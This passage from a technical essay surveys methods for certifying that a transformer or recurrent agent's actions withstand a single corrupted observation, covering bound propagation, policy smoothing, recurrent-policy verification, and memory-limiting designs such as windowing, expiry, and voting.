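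$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y .$$

When $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, the upper limit on their product is $x$. This limit is exact at $y = 1$, but at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ the limit is 1 and the true product is 0. Such gaps compound over the layers.

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with up to three layers that classified texts as positive or negative. They moved one word's embedding in texts of up to 32 words, or two embeddings in texts of up to 16, and looked for the largest movement they could prove would not change the classification. The table shows the results for one word in ten Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with movement measured as Euclidean distance. The last column gives the distance to the nearest actual word that changed the classification.

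| Layers | Certified, most sensitive position | Certified, average over positions | Nearest word that changes the verdict, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to a harmful word hardly changes with depth, but the certified distance shrinks to a seventh, so most of the shrinkage probably comes from the proof method and not from the network. A cruder method that tracks only an interval for each number did far worse, with an average certified distance of $7 \times 10^{-10}$ for three layers. The table also shows that averaging over positions overstates the guarantee for an error at the most sensitive position, where errors can occur. In the three-layer model, the average certified distance is 1.7 times the distance at that position.

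Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, narrow the gaps in the products. For two numbers between 0 and 1, $y$ is as valid an upper limit as $x$, and the smaller of the two is better than either. But "the smaller of the two" isn't a flat surface, and carrying both surfaces through the network would double the work again and again. They write it with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$, for which verifiers of simpler networks already have good limits:

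$$\min(x,y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, y .$$

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the program can choose a different $\alpha$ for each product. One version picks 0 or 1 by a quick rule. The other adjusts all the $\alpha$ values by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

They tested models with one to six layers and a width of 512, along with the four-layer TinyBERT. Each of the 1,400 verification tasks perturbed a single word. The new limits made little difference for one-layer models. For six-layer models, the quick rule certified distances up to 1.8 times those of the 2020 method, and gradient descent up to 3.6 times. On one of the two datasets, a six-layer task took an average of 11 seconds with the 2020 method, 13 with the quick rule and 974 with gradient descent.

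Both sets of models are text classifiers without a causal mask, and both use a simplified normalisation that is easier to bound. A causal mask should make certification easier, because positions before the corrupted token keep exact values. The bounds would probably be loosest when the corrupted token is at the front of the window, where it can affect every later position.

Liu and colleagues point out that such tests are less useful for language because the region around a word's embedding may contain few real words or none. This is less of a problem for the robot, since a range sensor can return any value near the true one. But a false reading that shows a clear aisle instead of a pallet may differ from the true reading by much more than the certified distance.

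### One check for each slot

With a window of K steps, the certificate for one false reading consists of K checks, one for each slot that the reading occupies as it ages. For the robot, that means thirty checks, from step 20 through step 49. If all of them succeed, the false reading changes nothing.

The robot doesn't need to know the true reading for this. If the received reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, then the true one is within $\varepsilon$ of the received one. A proof that covers every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the received one therefore covers the true one too.

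Any reading could be the false one, so the program has to check every occupied slot at every step. A run of 300 steps with K = 30 needs 8,565 checks. At the speeds measured for the six-layer classifiers, these would take about 27 hours with the 2020 method and 97 days with gradient descent. These times are rough, because the measurements used other inputs and included a search for the largest certified distance, which would take longer than a single yes-or-no check at a fixed $\varepsilon$. For an agent that keeps its whole history, the number of checks grows with the square of the run's length, reaching 45,150 for 300 steps.

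Separate proofs for each slot don't cover two false readings in the same window, because a robot might keep the same action when either reading is wrong but change it when both are. The program therefore has to cover all 435 pairs of slots, or let every slot vary at once, which gives a smaller certified distance.

The program also can't finish the checks in advance, because the proof for lag 29 depends on readings that don't exist when the false one arrives. It can check each action just before the robot carries it out and stop the robot if the proof fails. This is a useful safeguard, but to guarantee at step 20 that all thirty actions will be safe, the program would have to cover every history that could follow.

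### Smoothing the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly, which avoids step-by-step proofs. In Pong, for example, an error that changes a move while the ball is flying away from the paddle hardly matters. A certificate that requires every action to stay the same fails at such a move, even though the player loses nothing.

Their method, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation as it arrives. An adversary may add errors $\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \dots$ of its own, subject to a budget for the whole episode:

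$$\sqrt{\|\epsilon_1\|^2 + \|\epsilon_2\|^2 + \dots} \;\le\; B .$$

It can spend the budget on one large error or spread it out. An error of size 1 in a single reading costs as much as errors of size 0.1 in a hundred readings. Suppose that without the adversary the agent reaches some reward target with probability at least $p$. With the adversary, it still reaches the target with probability at least

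$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p$ is 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 when $B$ equals $\sigma$, 0.63 when $B$ is twice $\sigma$ and 0.25 when it is three times $\sigma$.

The same formula has been standard for image classifiers since 2019, but the old proof doesn't carry over to episodes. That proof compares two distributions of noisy inputs that have the same round shape and differ only by a fixed shift. In an episode, the adversary can watch the agent's first action, infer something about the noise in the first observation, and choose its second error accordingly. For example, it might push the second reading up whenever the first noisy reading was high and down otherwise. The shift then depends on the noise, and the distribution of observation sequences is no longer round.

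The new proof shows that this adaptiveness gains the adversary nothing in the worst case. Given everything that has happened so far, the next noisy observation is still a Gaussian around a shifted centre, and only the length of the shift matters for the worst case, not its direction. Working backwards from the last step, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly move all of the remaining budget one step earlier, until an adversary that uses it all on the first observation is as strong as any other. The worst case for a whole episode is therefore a single false reading at the start. They also construct a one-step game in which such a reading does exactly the damage that the formula allows, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions about the task.

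The proof covers policies that read their history. It treats the agent and the environment as one system whose next output may depend on everything before it, and it assumes nothing about the agent's network. The theorem would therefore hold for a transformer that reads thousands of observations, wherever an old error sits in the context and however much attention it receives. The guarantee also covers relay and influence through consequences.

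This depends on storing each noisy observation once and reusing it. If a program drew fresh noise every time it reread an observation, the same error would appear in K copies, each with its own noise, and would count as $\sqrt K$ times larger, or 5.5 times for K = 30.

The method's drawback is that, to withstand one reading that is wrong by 1, the robot must do its job with noise of roughly that size in every reading. A long history may help, because a policy that averages thirty noisy readings of the same aisle reduces noise of 0.5 to 0.09. But if only one reading shows the pallet, the noise hides it about as effectively as an attacker would. The method also needs observations to which one can sensibly add Gaussian noise, so it doesn't easily apply to a language-model agent that reads a false tool result in words.

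Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise and estimated their performance without attacks from 10,000 episodes per setting. In a one-round version of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, and in the pole-balancing task Cartpole, the guaranteed reward of smoothed agents was higher than the reward undefended agents got under attack. In a full game of Pong, which ends when a player has 21 points, the certificate was useless. The theorem has to hold even in an environment where one early error ruins everything that follows, whereas in Pong a lost point barely affects the next one. The proof gives no stronger guarantee for environments in which the effect of an error fades, as it does in the scalar example with its factor of 0.9.

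### Policies with a running memory

Verifiers of recurrent policies analyze the policy and its environment as one system. An old observation can affect a later action only through the network's memory, a vector of fixed size, or through the state of the world. The verifier can therefore track the set of all possible pairs of world state and memory from step to step.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) does this in two ways. The fast method is bound propagation through time, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The exact method encodes all the steps as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The paper shows why the exact method is needed with a three-neuron network whose output is always 0. The fast method gives upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two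 and three steps, because it treats two neurons as independent when both depend on the same input. This is the same loss of direction that turned 0.9 into 1.3, and here the error grows with every step.

The largest policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing with wind, it took 396 to 553 seconds to decide whether the craft's tilt would be within a given limit ten steps ahead. A 2023 method took three to four times as long, and a 2019 method exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds from the sixth step on. In a task with several agents, whose policies had two layers of 8 units, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

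For some tasks, Hosseini and colleagues could prove safety for an unlimited time. They look for an invariant, a set of states and memories that includes the starting point and that the system never leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. They found invariants for a Cartpole policy with two layers of 16 units, and each check on that policy took at most 12 seconds. They also prove that no algorithm can decide every question about safety over unlimited time. The physics in these tests is a piecewise-linear approximation, so the guarantees hold for the approximation.

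In their experiments, the starting position and the environment are uncertain, but the agents observe the world without error. The method also accepts a set of possible starting memories, which would be enough to describe a false reading. One could begin the check at step 21, with the true state of the warehouse and every memory that a false reading at step 20 could have produced. A successful proof would cover both halves of the certificate at once.

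Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that exact worst-case proofs suit such policies. Bounding each memory variable separately allows combinations that no real history could produce, so a verifier may report a danger that can't occur. Counting exactly how many of the possible memories lead to a bad action is #P-hard, which means there is no known efficient way to do it. They instead estimate the share of memories that do so from random samples, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. To discard impossible memories, they train a classifier on memories that the policy produces when it runs.

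This filter could remove the cases that matter for a corrupted observation. A false reading may put the network into a memory it never had in normal operation, and the classifier would probably reject that memory as impossible. One would have to train the classifier on corrupted histories as well. The result would also be a frequency rather than a worst case, so it could miss the rare bad memory that an attacker looks for.

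Applying the exact method to a transformer would be harder. If a program rereads a fixed window, its memory is the list of the last K steps, so the same mathematics applies in principle. But the robot's list holds 90 tokens instead of 64 numbers, and the products and exponentials in attention aren't piecewise linear. Ten steps also cover only a third of the time the false reading spends in the window. If the context keeps growing, the set of variables isn't fixed.

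### Designs that limit persistence

One can also change the agent so that there is less to prove. Three designs limit how long or how strongly a single reading can affect the agent, but each also reduces the agent's memory.

With a window of 5 steps instead of 30, the direct influence of a false reading ends after 5 actions, and a verifier needs 5 checks per reading. But the robot also forgets a pallet five steps after last seeing it. Whether that matters depends on the task. In Cartpole, one frame contains everything the agent needs, and Kumar and colleagues found that undefended agents were much more vulnerable to attack when they read five frames instead of one. This is probably because the adversary could alter 20 numbers instead of 4. In Pong, a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the agent needs earlier frames too.

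**Expiry of old entries.** A program can give each entry its own lifetime. Range readings might last 30 steps, while the instruction to deliver a crate stays until the robot has delivered it. This loses less information than a short window does, but the robot has to observe again anything it still needs to know after an entry expires, and it loses facts that it could observe only once. Expiry must also apply to everything derived from an entry. If the agent copies "aisle clear" into its notes at step 45 and the note gets a fresh 30 steps, the error can persist indefinitely through copies, as the wrong count did in Serval's ledger experiment. To prevent this, each note must expire with the oldest entry it is based on, and the program must recompute any cached states that the expired entry influenced. With free-form text, it's hard to tell which entries a note is based on.

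**Voting over subsets of the history.** Suppose the program splits the thirty readings in the window into ten groups of three, runs the policy separately on each group and takes the action with the most votes. A false reading is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is seven to stop and three to drive on, one false reading can at most make it 6–4, and the robot still stops. Whenever the winner leads by more than two votes, no error in a single reading, however large, can change the action. This guarantee requires ten runs of the policy and a vote count, but no Lipschitz constant or bound propagation.

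To protect later actions, the vote has to pass this test at every step until the reading leaves the window. The program must also keep the groups separate. If they share cached states, or if the agent writes one group's conclusions into a shared memory, the false reading can influence several votes.

Voting can't combine readings from different groups. If one reading shows the pallet and another shows that the robot is heading towards it, a policy that never receives both together can't respond properly. Larger, overlapping groups make this less of a problem but weaken the guarantee. With random groups of 12 out of 30 readings, a false reading is in about 40 per cent of the groups and could change all of their votes, so the winner must lead by more than 80 percentage points. Voting can also discard a true fact that appears in only one reading. If only one of ten groups contains the reading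 that shows the pallet, the robot drives on. Any design that makes the robot ignore an arbitrary false reading has this problem, because it also makes the robot ignore a true one.

None of these designs undoes an action the robot has already taken. How quickly the robot recovers from such an action still depends on the factor $\rho$.

### Transformer agents with long contexts

None of the methods described here has produced a certificate for a transformer agent with a long context, though other published work may have. Bound propagation has been applied to small text classifiers that make one decision. Liu and colleagues list transformer-based controllers as future work. The verifiers for recurrent policies cover closed loops, but only with small networks and, unless they use invariants, only over a few steps.

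Some work on robust language-model agents addresses a different problem, damage to the network itself. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to withstand such damage, including noise in the network's hidden states and rounding of its weights. Removing a fifth of the channels in the feed-forward layers almost destroyed an agent's performance on the shopping benchmark WebShop, which shows why this robustness is needed. But their theorems concern the training process under random disturbances and do not bound how much a false observation can affect a trained agent.

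Policy smoothing is the closest to being usable, because its theorem already covers a transformer with numerical observations and a context of any length. It still lacks a demonstration that such an agent can work well with enough noise in its readings over episodes longer than a round of Pong. An experiment in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has up to 999 steps to climb a hill, offers some encouragement for the robot's several hundred steps. Kumar and colleagues certified the probability of success over the whole episode, although with a small network that read five frames.
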